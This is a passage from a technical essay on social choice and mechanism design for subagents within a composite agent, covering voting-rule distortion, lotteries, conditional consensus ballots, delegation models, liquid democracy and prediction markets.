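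So no deterministic rule can have a distortion below 3, and in 2020 researchers found one that achieves exactly 3. A later and simpler rule, Plurality Veto, also achieves 3. It gives each option one point per first-choice vote. Each voter in turn then removes a point from the option they like least among those that still have points. The option that loses the last point wins. In the values example, K would start with no points, so it could not win.

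Anshelevich and Postl (2016), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, prove that random dictatorship among $n$ voters with equal chances has a distortion of $3 - 2/n$. The reason is simple. Let X be the cheapest option and $d(i,X)$ voter $i$'s distance from it. If the lottery draws voter $i$, whose favourite is Y, then Y is no further from $i$ than X is, so X and Y are at most $2d(i,X)$ apart. Each of the other $n-1$ voters pays at most that much more than under X, and voter $i$ pays nothing extra. Averaged over all the possible draws, the extra cost is at most $2(n-1)/n$ times the total cost of X, so

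$\text{distortion} \le 1 + \frac{2(n-1)}{n} = 3 - \frac{2}{n}$

The bound is tight. Suppose X and W are one unit apart, 99 voters are at X, and one voter is halfway between them but very slightly prefers W. The voters' total distance is 0.5 from X and 99.5 from W. The lottery has only a 1% chance of picking W, but that raises the expected total distance to 1.49, which is 2.98 times the minimum.

Feldman, Fiat and Golomb (2015) prove in *On Voting and Facility Location* that no strategyproof lottery can guarantee a distortion below 3 in every space if ballots name only a favourite. For lotteries that use full rankings, they prove only that the distortion can reach 7/3, in a model where the positions of the options are public. If a rule has only the rankings, a stricter limit follows for three or more options. A rule that sometimes rejects a unanimous favourite has unlimited distortion, because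 all the voters might be located exactly at that favourite, making its total distance from them zero. A rule with finite distortion must therefore respect unanimity, and by Gibbard's theorem, any strategyproof rule that does so is a random dictatorship. Equal chances work best when all voters count equally, so $3 - 2/n$ is the lowest distortion a strategyproof rule can guarantee from rankings alone.

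Ensuring honest voting increases distortion less in simpler settings. With only two options, a lottery can choose each with a chance proportional to the square of its number of votes. Anshelevich and Postl show that this lottery has a distortion of 2, the best possible. It is also strategyproof, since voting for the option one likes less can only raise that option's chance. If the voters and options all lie on a line, Feldman and colleagues achieve a distortion of 2 with a strategyproof lottery that favours ballots near the middle of the line.

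Lotteries that ignore incentives can get well below 3. The best guarantee had stood at 2.753 for more than three years, but in 2026 it fell to 2.5 and then to Shah's 2.1441. In September, Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) lowered it to 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. The main ideas of their proof came from OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. No lottery can do better than 2.1126. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, still list 2.1248 and 2.1126 as the best known bounds in November. They also prove that a lottery over two well-chosen options can always get very slightly below 3. No such lottery can guarantee less than 7/3.

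The new rules come from a game in which two players each choose an option and a randomly chosen voter decides which of the two wins. The best random strategy is a lottery over the options, called a maximal lottery. Cai and colleagues start from a version in which one player draws several options from a lottery, and the voter picks a favourite from all the players' options. With two draws, the resulting lottery has a distortion of 7/3. Their best rule replaces the number of draws with a more flexible formula.

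By Gibbard's theorem, these rules must sometimes reward lying. In the values example, a maximal lottery picks K for certain if all three subagents are honest, because K is the Condorcet winner. Suppose A again lies by ranking K last, reporting the order P, Q, R, K. Now P beats Q, Q beats K and K beats P, and the maximal lottery picks P with probability 10/15, Q with 4/15 and K with 1/15. A's expected utility rises from 0.7 to 0.713, while B's falls to 0.31 and C's to 0.05.

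Distances may be a poor model of what subagents want. The main alternative allows any utilities, provided that each voter's utilities add up to 1 across the options. Shah explains that some such convention is essential, because rankings don't show whether one voter's utilities are a thousand times larger than another's. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023) compares rules under this convention by their distortion, which here is the ratio of the best possible total utility to the total that the rule achieves. With $m$ options, distortion grows in proportion to $m^2$ for the best deterministic rule, $m^{1.5}$ for random dictatorship and $\sqrt{m}$ for the best lottery. For a hundred options, these are 10,000, 1,000 and 10, ignoring constant factors.

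Random dictatorship does badly here because it can miss an option that is almost everyone's close second choice. In the values example, which is a mild case, the lottery's weighted average utility is 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345, about half of K's 0.7.

Giving up unanimity can reduce this loss while still giving subagents no reason to lie. Half of the time, the harmonic rule picks an option uniformly at random. Otherwise, it picks an option with probability proportional to its points, where each ballot gives 1 point to the first choice, 1/2 to the second, 1/3 to the third and so on. A subagent's ranking adds fixed amounts to the options' chances whatever the others do, so an honest ranking is best. Gkatzelis and colleagues report that the harmonic rule comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible $\sqrt{m}$. But it can pick an option that every subagent ranks last, and its distortion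 is unbounded when costs are distances.

### Bargaining before the draw

Newberry and Ord instead seek compromise by letting the delegates in their moral parliament make deals before the lottery. Under proportional chances voting, each delegate has one vote on each question. Before voting, delegates may swap votes on one question for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. The lottery is the same as in random dictatorship, but a delegate who has made a deal may vote for something other than their favourite option.

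Newberry and Ord give two reasons for this design. A minority always keeps some chance of winning, so a majority cannot ignore it. Every vote also shifts the odds, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. Suppose two subagents have weights of 60% and 40%, and each values its own favourite option at 1, a compromise at 0.7 and the other's favourite at 0. The larger subagent would get its favourite under majority rule, but the lottery gives it an expected value of only 0.6, so it would prefer the compromise. If its weight were above 70%, it would prefer the lottery.

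The lottery might pick an option that nearly everyone rejects. Newberry and Ord's answer is never to hold it. Their delegates are imaginary, so they can bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord accept that members of a real parliament would eventually notice this. Strategic subagents that share many decisions would notice too, and would then vote as they do under plurality.

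Heitzig and colleagues mention a variant that makes such accidents rarer, in which the group keeps drawing ballots until some option has two votes. If 1% of voters back one option and everyone else backs another, the minority option's chance of winning falls from 1% to about 0.03%. With three or more options, though, the variant cannot be strategyproof, because it respects unanimity and is not a random dictatorship.

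Kira's dinner shows how much the outcome depends on deals between delegates. If her delegates vote for their favourites, the pork pie gets 40 votes from the human-welfare delegates, the clam linguine gets 30 and the lentil curry gets 10. The other 20 delegates only forbid pork, so they can accept either the linguine or the curry. Newberry and Ord still expect the curry to win, because most delegates have a reason to talk others out of the pie, and some have a reason to talk others out of the linguine.

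But the human-welfare delegates like the curry least, so a guarantee of curry is the worst result they could get, and they have no reason to agree to it if only dinner is under discussion. A bargain over this one meal would more naturally settle on the linguine, which is their second choice, the first choice of another 30 delegates and acceptable to the 20 who forbid pork. To get the curry, its supporters would have to offer the human-welfare delegates something on a later decision that they care about more. Newberry and Ord allow such trades. Dinner's low stakes for human welfare matter only when delegates can trade across decisions, because within a single decision a delegate compares the options only with one another.

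### Who would keep a deal?

The values example is a better test of whether the lottery rewards compromise, because all three subagents prefer K to the lottery. The table shows each subagent's expected utility, depending on which subagents vote for K while the rest vote for their favourites.

| Subagents voting for K | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A and B | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.775 |
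| A and C | 0.455 | 0.805 | 0.455 |
| B and C | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If all three agree to vote for K, each can gain by breaking the agreement. A gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82 if it votes for P while the others vote for K. Likewise, B can get 0.805 and C 0.775. When a subagent with weight $w$ votes for K instead of its favourite, it always loses $0.3w$, and each of the others gains $0.7w$. For example, when A votes for K, A loses 0.12 and B and C gain 0.28 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each subagent does best by voting for its favourite whatever the others do, but all three would be better off if they all voted for K.

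Plurality voting supports the compromise better in this case, because P would win if B or C switched back. Under the lottery, a subagent that switches back reduces K's chance only by its own share. This property makes random dictatorship strategyproof, but it also removes any penalty for breaking a deal.

Suppose now that promises are binding. Any two subagents gain by making a deal, compared with no deal at all, but the one left out gains even more. If A and B agree on K, they get 0.525 each while C gets 0.775, which is more than C would get by joining them. So each subagent would like the other two to compromise without it. If C refuses to join, A and B still do best to make a deal between themselves, and C may count on that. (The section on bargaining over procedures returns to such opening positions.)

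Binding promises between pairs are therefore not enough to secure K. The subagents need an agreement under which each votes for K only if all the others do, and A and B must not be able to make a separate deal instead if C refuses.

Repetition could replace a contract if the same kind of decision kept coming up and everyone could see the votes. Suppose that after any breach all three vote for their favourites forever. A would then gain 0.12 once by cheating and lose 0.3 on every later decision. A does better to keep the deal if it values each decision at least 29% as much as the one before, and B and C need even less patience. But the threat is weak because, after A cheats, B and C would do better to keep voting for K, and A would keep benefiting from their votes.

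### Votes with conditions attached

Several designs build the condition into the ballot, so nobody has to rely on a promise. The first comes from *Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010). Each voter names a proposed consensus and a fall-back option. If everyone proposes the same consensus, it wins. Otherwise, the group draws one ballot at random and takes that ballot's fall-back option.

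In the values example, all three subagents can propose K and name their favourites as fall-backs. If A proposes anything else, the whole group returns to the lottery and A gets 0.40 instead of 0.82. So nobody gains by breaking the agreement alone. The rule is not strategyproof, since the best proposal depends on what the others propose. If there were two compromises, one better for A and the other better for B, the subagents would still have to settle on one. A single objector can also block any consensus, so a fourth subagent with a weight of 1% that put no value on K could send the others back to the lottery.

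*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) also describes a second version, in which voters need not all name the same proposal. Each voter also rates all the options. The group draws one ballot, and that ballot's proposed consensus wins if every voter rates it at least as highly as the fall-back lottery. Otherwise, the group holds the fall-back lottery. This helps voters who would accept the same compromise but have not coordinated, though a single objector can still block it.

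To allow partial agreement, a procedure could ask voters which options they approve of, draw one ballot and pick the most widely approved option on it. But this lets voters free-ride again. If A, B and C all approve K as well as their favourites, K wins for certain. If C then stops approving K, K is still the most approved option on A's and B's ballots, and C gets 0.775 on average.

Heitzig and colleagues therefore make each approval conditional, in a procedure they call Maximal Partial Consensus, or MaxParC. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 30 means that the voter approves the option if fewer than 30% of all voters do not approve it. A rating of 100 is unconditional approval, and 0 is a refusal. Since each approval may depend on the others, the procedure finds, for each option, the largest group of voters whose conditions all hold when exactly that group approves.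 It then draws a ballot at random and, from the options that voter approves, picks the one that the most voters approve.

Suppose subagents A, B and C in the values example have 40, 35 and 25 ballots, and each rates its favourite 100 and K 1. A rating of 1 means that a subagent approves K only if everyone else does too. This condition is met for all three, so K wins for certain. If C lowers its rating of K to 0, its 25 ballots no longer approve K, so A's and B's conditions fail. All the ballots then go back to the subagents' favourites, and C's expected utility falls from 0.7 to 0.25.

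Heitzig and colleagues prove that, in a group of three factions much like this one, such ballots form a strong equilibrium, meaning that no faction or coalition of factions can gain by changing its ballots. This holds even if one faction has a majority. They also show that if two factions share a compromise and the third likes only its own favourite, the compromise wins with a probability equal to the two factions' combined weight, and the third faction's favourite wins the rest of the time. The fourth subagent, with 1% of the weight, could therefore no longer block K, which would win 99% of the time.

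But there can be other equilibria, and in some of them a subagent gains by refusing to compromise. Suppose C rates K 0, and A and B each rate it 26, so that they approve it even without C. K then wins with probability 0.75 and R with 0.25. If A or B withdrew, the other's condition would fail and both would drop from 0.525 to their shares in the lottery, so neither withdraws. C gets 0.775 and has no reason to join. MaxParC lets subagents make the all-or-nothing agreement they need, but it does not determine whether they will make it or let one of them hold out.

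The Nash Lottery, which Heitzig and colleagues also study, does the bargaining automatically. Voters rate the options, and a computer finds the winning chances that maximise

$\sum_i w_i \ln\left(\sum_x r_{ix}p_x\right)$

where $w_i$ is voter $i$'s weight, $r_{ix}$ its rating of option $x$, and $p_x$ the chance that $x$ wins. From honest ratings in the values example, the result is K for certain. But if A rates K 0 while the others stay honest, the Nash Lottery gives P a 40% chance and K a 60% chance, and A gets 0.82 again. The others can protect themselves by understating how much they like K. If A, B and C rate it 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, no better than the plain lottery, a tie-breaking rule still selects K, and A's refusal would send everyone back to the lottery. Heitzig and colleagues conjecture that ballots of this kind form a strong equilibrium but have not proved it.

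Heitzig and Simmons also tested these methods in more than 2.5 million simulated group decisions, with voters who ranged from lazy to strategic. They scored each voter's satisfaction from 0 for the least preferred option to 100% for the favourite. Average satisfaction was 57% under random dictatorship, 61% under MaxParC and the Nash Lottery, and about 67% under plurality and most of the other majority methods. MaxParC was also much less random, with about 60% of random dictatorship's entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the winner is). Under MaxParC, the most likely option had a 65% chance of winning on average. The two versions with a proposed consensus did no better than random dictatorship, probably because unanimous agreement was rarely possible.

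In a later online experiment with real participants and money at stake, Heitzig and colleagues found that a sizable share preferred MaxParC, but participants in the majority strongly preferred majority methods. Heitzig and Simmons recommend lotteries mainly for frequent, everyday decisions. They point out that few people would let a coin toss decide which of two newlyweds rules the household for good, but tossing a coin for each small decision would at least let wins and losses even out.

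## Giving each subagent a domain, or choosing one to decide

A lottery over subagents ignores what a question is about and which subagent knows most about it. Under domain delegation, the subagents instead divide the types of question among themselves once, and each then decides alone on every question of its type. One subagent might control how a person spends money, and another how they spend their evenings. The group can also choose a delegate for each question as it comes up, usually the subagent that knows most about it, and limit what the delegate may do. The delegate is supposed to serve the group, whereas a subagent with its own domain may use it for its own ends.

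### Fixed domains

The owner of a domain has no reason to misreport its preferences, because it reports only to itself. This is true for any number of options, so domains avoid the trouble that voting has with three or more. But an owner has no reason to compromise either. In the values example, whichever subagent owned the question would choose its favourite, and none of them would choose K. The other two would get nothing from that decision and would have to rely on their own domains. (The section on bargaining works out what they gain if each owns the questions it cares about most.)

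Domain delegation is strategyproof only if each owner's preferences within its domain do not depend on what the others choose in theirs. Suppose one subagent chooses the food and another chooses the wine. If the second wants red with meat and white with fish, it has to guess what the first will order. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that such cases must exist, because two yes-or-no domains have four combined outcomes and neither owner can choose among all four alone.

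Owners can also harm each other even when neither has to guess. Suppose A and B each own a domain containing an option worth +1 to the owner and −2 to the other subagent. The table gives A's utility, then B's.

| | B declines its option | B takes its option |
|---|---|---|
| A declines its option | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A takes its option | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Each owner gains 1 by taking the option, whatever the other does, so both take it and end up at −1 instead of 0. This happens because each owner ignores the loss it causes outside its domain, although neither has lied or made a mistake.

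Subagents must also define their domains before they know what questions will come up. A new question may fit two domains or none, and each subagent gains by claiming that it falls in its own. Matching domains to weights is hard too, because a subagent with 40% of the weight could get 40% of the types of question, and those may contain nearly everything that matters.

### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that rights to decide can conflict with unanimous preferences, even over matters that look private. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and likes least the thought of Lewd enjoying it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and likes least that nobody should. Sen compares the options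 in pairs:

1. Prude reads it, or nobody does. This concerns only Prude's own reading, so Prude decides, and he prefers nobody.
2. Lewd reads it, or nobody does. This concerns only Lewd's own reading, so Lewd decides, and he prefers to read it.
3. Prude reads it, or Lewd does. Both would rather it were Prude.

Every option now loses to another. Sen proved that no rule can avoid such cycles for every possible set of preferences if it respects unanimity and gives each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options.

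The table above contains the same cycle. B controls its domain, so "both take" ranks above "only A takes", because B prefers −1 to −2. A controls its domain, so "only A takes" ranks above "neither takes". But A and B both prefer "neither takes" to "both take".

Prude's disapproval of Lewd's reading is enough to produce the paradox, even though the reading affects him in no other way. Subagents that share one life will often care what the whole agent does, so few of their domains are likely to be private enough to avoid the problem.

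The usual reply is that owners can trade their rights. Lewd can promise to leave the book alone if Prude reads it, since both prefer this outcome to Lewd reading it. Similarly, A and B can agree that both will decline. These deals need enforcement, because each party would gain by breaking them. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather not read it, so somebody would have to check that he actually did. A and B would each gain 1 by breaking their agreement.

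As under the lottery, repetition can help if each owner sees what the other did. If a single breach ends the agreement for good, each owner does better by keeping the agreement, as long as that owner values each round at least half as much as the one before.

The owners must also know each other's preferences, because subagents can gain by misrepresenting their preferences when they trade rights, just as they can when they trade votes. In both kinds of trade, a deal between two subagents may harm a third.

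### Dividing a budget

Money is the easiest thing to divide into domains, because each subagent can own a share equal to its weight and spend it as it likes. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend this way of giving to charity. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a moral theory on which a dollar spent on deworming does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the two theories measure good on the same scale, a dollar for deworming has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and a dollar for soup kitchens has an expected value of 2.6. An agent that maximises the weighted sum gives everything to deworming, while one that uses proportional shares gives 40% to soup kitchens.

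Proportional shares also need no common scale, and they limit fanaticism, because even a theory on which one charity saves souls from eternal damnation gets only its own share of the budget.

The method gives no answer when a decision cannot be split, such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley. Splitting can also be the worst choice. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, 10 giraffes are in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries are in another. Jane has enough bricks to block either shaft and save the animals inside, but she is torn between two theories that disagree about which to block. If she divides the bricks equally between the theories, half go to each shaft and every animal dies. Leaving both shafts open saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, which is second-best on both theories.

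Even when money is easy to split, subagents may spend their shares undoing each other's work. Suppose Jane is torn equally between a theory on which more births are good and one on which they are bad. The first theory's subagent would fund fertility treatment, and the second's would fund contraception. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' figures, spending half the budget on either cause is worth 5 on one theory and −5 on the other, while spending half on malaria nets is worth 1.5 on both.

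If each theory funds its own cause, both end up at 0. If both fund nets, both get 3. But if they agree to fund nets and one breaks the agreement, it gets 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 and the other gets −3.5, so this has the same structure as the case of A and B. Kaczmarek and colleagues let the theories make binding contracts, and choose the contract with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each gets if they fail to agree. Here that means spending everything on nets.

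Two subagents can make a contract only if each has something the other wants. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine George, who has saved for his dream car and is torn between common-sense morality and utilitarianism. Under common-sense morality he may buy the car, but under utilitarianism he should give the money away. The utilitarian part has nothing that the common-sense part wants, so it cannot trade for the other's share of the money. They count this as an advantage, because a demanding theory cannot take over the whole budget.

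### A delegate that knows more

When subagents disagree about facts, the group may want the best-informed one to decide. In the facts example, appointing the strongest subagent works as well as the best weighted vote. (The comparison of procedures covers how sure the group must be about which subagent is strongest.) But an expert may also want something different from what the others want.

The economist Bengt Holmström built the standard model of this problem in the late 1970s. The group wants an action $a$ equal to the state of the world, $\theta$, which only the delegate knows. The group's loss is $(a-\theta)^2$. The delegate's loss is $(a-\theta-b)^2$, so its ideal action is always higher than the group's by $b$, its bias. The group cannot pay the delegate, but it can decide in advance which actions to allow.

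In the standard example, $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The group then does best to set a maximum action $c$ and allow everything below it. In low states, the delegate takes its own favourite action, $\theta + b$. When $\theta$ is above $c - b$, the delegate wants more than the maximum and settles for $c$. Moving the maximum changes the action only in those high states, so the group should set $c$ equal to their average:

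$c = \frac{(c-b)+1}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad c = 1-b$

The lowest action the delegate ever wants is $b$, so it uses actions from $b$ to $1-b$, a range of width $1-2b$. The group's expected loss is $b^2 - \frac{4}{3}b^3$. The table compares this with the loss from giving the delegate complete freedom.

| Bias | Highest action allowed | Actions the delegate uses | Loss with the limit | Loss with no limit |
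|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 only | 0.083 | 0.250 |

A group that ignores the delegate and always takes the action 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.083, so a delegate with a bias of 0.5 or more is useless to it. According to the reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025), Holmström found that the delegate's discretion grows as its preferences come closer to the group's.

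*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) finds that when there are only a few possible states, the group should leave gaps between the allowed actions, and a slightly larger bias usually raises every allowed action instead of narrowing the choice. The paper compares leaving gaps to a judge restricting the verdicts a jury may reach, so that jurors who are unsure about a murder cannot compromise by convicting on a lesser charge they know to be false.

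They also show that the group sometimes does better with a less knowledgeable delegate. In the uniform example, suppose a delegate with a bias of 0.2 learns only whether $\theta$ is in the lower or upper half, and can choose only 0.25 or 0.75. In the lower half the average state is 0.25, so the delegate would prefer 0.45. That is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so it chooses 0.25, as the group wants. The group's expected loss is 0.021, compared with 0.029 for a fully informed delegate with the same bias, which can shade every decision upwards.

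Delegation depends on the group keeping its promise not to overrule the delegate. If a delegate with a bias of 0.2 chooses 0.5, the others can work out that the state is 0.3 and would like to overrule the choice. But if the delegate expects to be overruled, it will choose differently, and its choice will no longer reveal the state.

Holmström's model also treats the group as having one goal, while subagents may have different goals. In the uniform example, they can still agree on a limit if they all want lower actions than the delegate, even if by different amounts. They can safely pick the median of their proposed maximums, as in the vote on the length of a hike.

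Combining decisions can make even a very biased delegate useful. In *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022), a delegate makes two decisions and wants both actions to be higher than the group wants, by the same amount. If the bias is at least 0.5 and the group treats the decisions separately, the group should leave the delegate no choice in either. But the group can instead fix the sum of the two actions and let the delegate choose the difference. The bias cancels out of the difference, so the delegate chooses the same difference the group would. In the uniform example, this cuts the expected loss from 1/6 to 1/12, however large the bias.

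### Delegation without known probabilities

All these limits depend on how likely each state is, which a composite agent may not know when it faces unforeseen decisions. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss over all states between 0 and 1.

If the group must choose one fixed set of allowed actions, it should give the delegate complete freedom when the delegate's bias $b$ is at most 0.5, and none otherwise. Any set that lets the decision respond to the delegate's information gives the delegate exactly what it wants in some state, where the group's loss is at least $b^2$. Always taking the action 0.5 keeps the loss to at most 1/4.

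The group does better by choosing the set at random. Suppose the bias is 0.5. With probability 1/3 the group requires the action 1/4, and with probability 2/3 it allows anything from 1/2 to 1. The group loses most from the required action in high states and from the delegate's freedom in low ones. In state 0 the expected loss is 1/3 × 1/16 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 3/16, and in state 1 it is 1/3 × 9/16 + 2/3 × 0 = 3/16. The expected loss is no higher in the states between, so the worst case falls from 0.25 to 0.1875.

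The best rule of all always allows one default action,

$a_0 = b\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}e^{\,1-1/b}\right)$

and never allows the actions just above it. Beyond this gap, the group sometimes allows a range of higher actions, with a minimum and maximum that it draws at random. For a bias of 0.5, the default is about 0.41, the gap extends to at least 0.59, and the worst-case loss is $a_0^2$, or about 0.166. The gap is necessary because in the lowest state the delegate wants 0.5 and would otherwise move up slightly from the default.

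He and colleagues describe a way to run this as an application process. The group announces the minimum of the higher range, and the delegate either accepts the default or applies for more freedom, which it gets with a fixed probability. The higher the state the delegate acts on, the less predictable its action becomes. Unpredictability leaves both sides worse off, which discourages the delegate from exaggerating.

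The rule leaves some freedom to any delegate with a bias below 1, whereas a delegate with a bias of 0.5 or more gets none when the state is uniformly distributed. So a group that worries about the worst case may have reason to give a very biased delegate more freedom if it does not know the probabilities. The same rule is still best if the group knows only an upper bound on the bias.

McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) prove in *Prior-Free Delegation* that combining decisions loses its advantage if the group knows nothing about how their states are distributed or related. The group can then do no better than delegate each decision separately. The proof assumes that losses add up across decisions and that the conflict of interest has a similar form in each. For example, if the group requires two actions to sum to 1 and both states turn out to be 1, it loses 1/2, the same as if it had taken the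 action 0.5 in both decisions.

### Chains of delegated votes

Each subagent can also choose its own delegate. In liquid democracy, each voter either votes or passes its vote to another voter, who may pass it on together with any others received. Colley, Grandi and Novaro (2021), in *Unravelling multi-agent ranked delegations*, point out that a vote passed on several times may end up with someone the original voter would not support. And if A delegates to B, B to C, and C to A, none of them votes. Colley and colleagues let each voter name backup delegates and a final vote of its own in case the earlier choices lead to a cycle.

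On questions of fact, delegating votes to better-informed subagents can raise or lower the group's accuracy. In the facts example, accuracy rises from 0.82 under simple majority to 0.9 if everyone delegates to the strongest subagent. But if the three weakest subagents know only the one that is right with probability 0.7, and delegate to it, that subagent holds four of the five votes, so the group's accuracy falls to 0.7 even though each of the three chose a delegate better than itself.

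The damage can be greater in a large group. Suppose 100 voters are each right with probability 0.6 and one more is right with probability 0.7. A direct vote is right about 98% of the time. If everyone delegates to the best voter, the average accuracy of the voters who decide goes up, but the group is right only 70% of the time. If only ten delegate, the group's accuracy still falls to about 93%, because the best voter's errors now count for eleven votes.

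Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia proved a general version of this in 2018. They showed that no local method of delegation, in which voters choose delegates knowing only about their own acquaintances, can pass two tests as groups grow large. The first is to do no harm, which means that any loss of accuracy compared with direct voting shrinks to nothing, whatever the group. The second is to bring a positive gain, which means improving accuracy by at least some fixed amount in some groups of every large size. A method that produces enough delegation to help in some groups will concentrate votes dangerously in others, such as one where everybody knows the same expert.

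*A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) explains that they also found an exception. Liquid democracy is at least as accurate as direct voting if a central authority sets a suitable limit on how many votes any delegate holds. A composite agent would need a part that could see all the delegations and enforce the limit.

*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) later showed that a central limit may be unnecessary if votes spread out by themselves. It models voters who choose their delegates partly at random. Delegation does no harm if, with high probability, the largest number of votes held by one delegate grows more slowly than the group, and if delegation raises average competence by at least a fixed amount. Three delegation methods meet these conditions and also bring a positive gain, for any continuous distribution of competence. In one, less confident voters are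 more likely to delegate.

For example, suppose 50 voters can only guess and 51 others are each right with probability 0.6. A direct vote is right about 85% of the time. Accuracy rises to about 93% if each guesser delegates to a different one of the better voters, but it rises just as much if the guessers abstain.

Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, makes a broader case for abstention. He finds that letting voters use only part of their voting power is a strong method compared with passing votes to others. In the facts example, five subagents with equal voting power can match the best weighted vote if the strongest uses all of its power, the second strongest uses 39% and the other three use 18% each. Because no votes are transferred, they can't accumulate with one delegate. Strnad also makes a stronger case for delegation in several steps than earlier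 work did, but still finds that it has inherent weaknesses.

His analysis assumes that voters share a goal and know exactly how reliable their information is. A subagent that wanted influence for its own ends would not hold back its votes. Shared errors are another problem, since a delegate can be wrong for the same reason as voters who did not delegate. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) extends the two tests to such cases and also applies them separately to each value of the voters' shared signal. This is stricter, since a method can be harmless on average and still do harm whenever the signal takes a particular value.

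### The dispute over modularity

Unlike votes and deals, fixed domains keep most subagents out of most decisions. The economist Robin Hanson argues that complex systems decay as their parts become entangled. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he describes how programmers add features to software haphazardly, making once-separate modules depend on one another. Each further change then takes more work, until it is easier to start again. He sees similar decay in legal systems and in firms. Firms tend to grow more slowly as they age, though older firms are no more likely to die.

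The computer scientist Daniel Lemire, whom Hanson quotes in *Why Does Software Rot?*, disagreed. Programmers have patched Linux and the Apache web server for decades, and Lemire thinks this has made such old software more flexible. Hanson replied that these systems last because they keep their core architecture. Adding things that fit the architecture is easy, but the more people add, the harder the architecture itself is to change. If Hanson is right, a composite agent with fixed domains could easily take on new decisions within them, but would find it increasingly hard to redraw their borders.

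A commenter in the online discussion *Scott Garrabrant rejects the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives axiom* extended Hanson's point to subagents, which Hanson was not writing about, and objected that an agent whose many parts weigh in on each decision causes exactly this breakdown of modularity. A reply suggested that entanglement may not be the real problem. When borders erode over time, subagents compete to find ways around them, and one's gain tends to be another's loss. If the agent lets them weigh in openly, they may be able to negotiate a compromise instead.

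This answer is a guess, based partly on introspection, and Hanson's examples do little to test it, because software modules become entangled without having goals or making deals. The case of A and B suggests that the answer depends on how much each subagent's choices affect the others. If A's decisions leave B worse off by 2 each time, B has a strong reason to interfere with A's domain, and both would do better to negotiate openly. But ten subagents form 45 pairs, and if every decision concerned all of them, they might lose more through bargaining than through the effects of each other's choices.

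## Prediction markets for pooling beliefs

On questions of fact, choosing the best voting weights or the best delegate requires knowing how accurate each subagent is, and neither method penalizes a subagent for exaggerating its accuracy. In a prediction market, subagents bet on the answer, so one that exaggerates loses money when it is wrong. The group treats the price of a bet on an answer as the probability that the answer is correct. The money can be any currency the subagents value, such as one that buys influence over later questions. A subagent's weight is its share of the starting money.

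### The contract and its price

The standard contract pays 1 if the answer is yes and nothing otherwise. Suppose it costs $p$, and a trader believes with probability $b$ that the answer is yes. The trader expects to gain $b - p$ on each contract, so it should buy if $b$ is above $p$. If $b$ is below $p$, it should buy the opposite contract, which pays 1 if the answer is no and costs $1 - p$. A trader that cares only about money, and is too small to move the price, therefore never expects to gain by betting against its own belief.

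In the market that Airiau and colleagues study, an operator sells equal numbers of yes and no contracts, so each pair brings in exactly the 1 that it will pay out. If traders spend $S_{yes}$ on one side and $S_{no}$ on the other, they buy $S_{yes}/p$ and $S_{no}/(1-p)$ contracts. These numbers are equal at the clearing price

$p = \frac{S_{yes}}{S_{yes} + S_{no}}$

In a small group, a single trader can easily move this price. Suppose the others have staked 1 on yes and 3 on no, and a rich trader is 90% sure of yes. The more it stakes, the more it pays for every contract. If it staked 26, the price would rise to 0.9 and it would expect no profit. Its expected profit is highest when it stakes about 4.2, which leaves the price at 0.63, well below its own estimate of 0.9.

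### Scoring rules and market makers

A scoring rule avoids this problem by paying a forecaster according to the probability it reported and what then happened. The rule is proper if the forecaster expects to earn most by reporting its true belief. Many natural rules are not proper. For example, if a rule pays $r$ when the event happens and $1-r$ when it doesn't, where $r$ is the reported probability, a forecaster that is 70% sure of the event expects 0.58 from reporting 0.7 but 0.70 from reporting 1.

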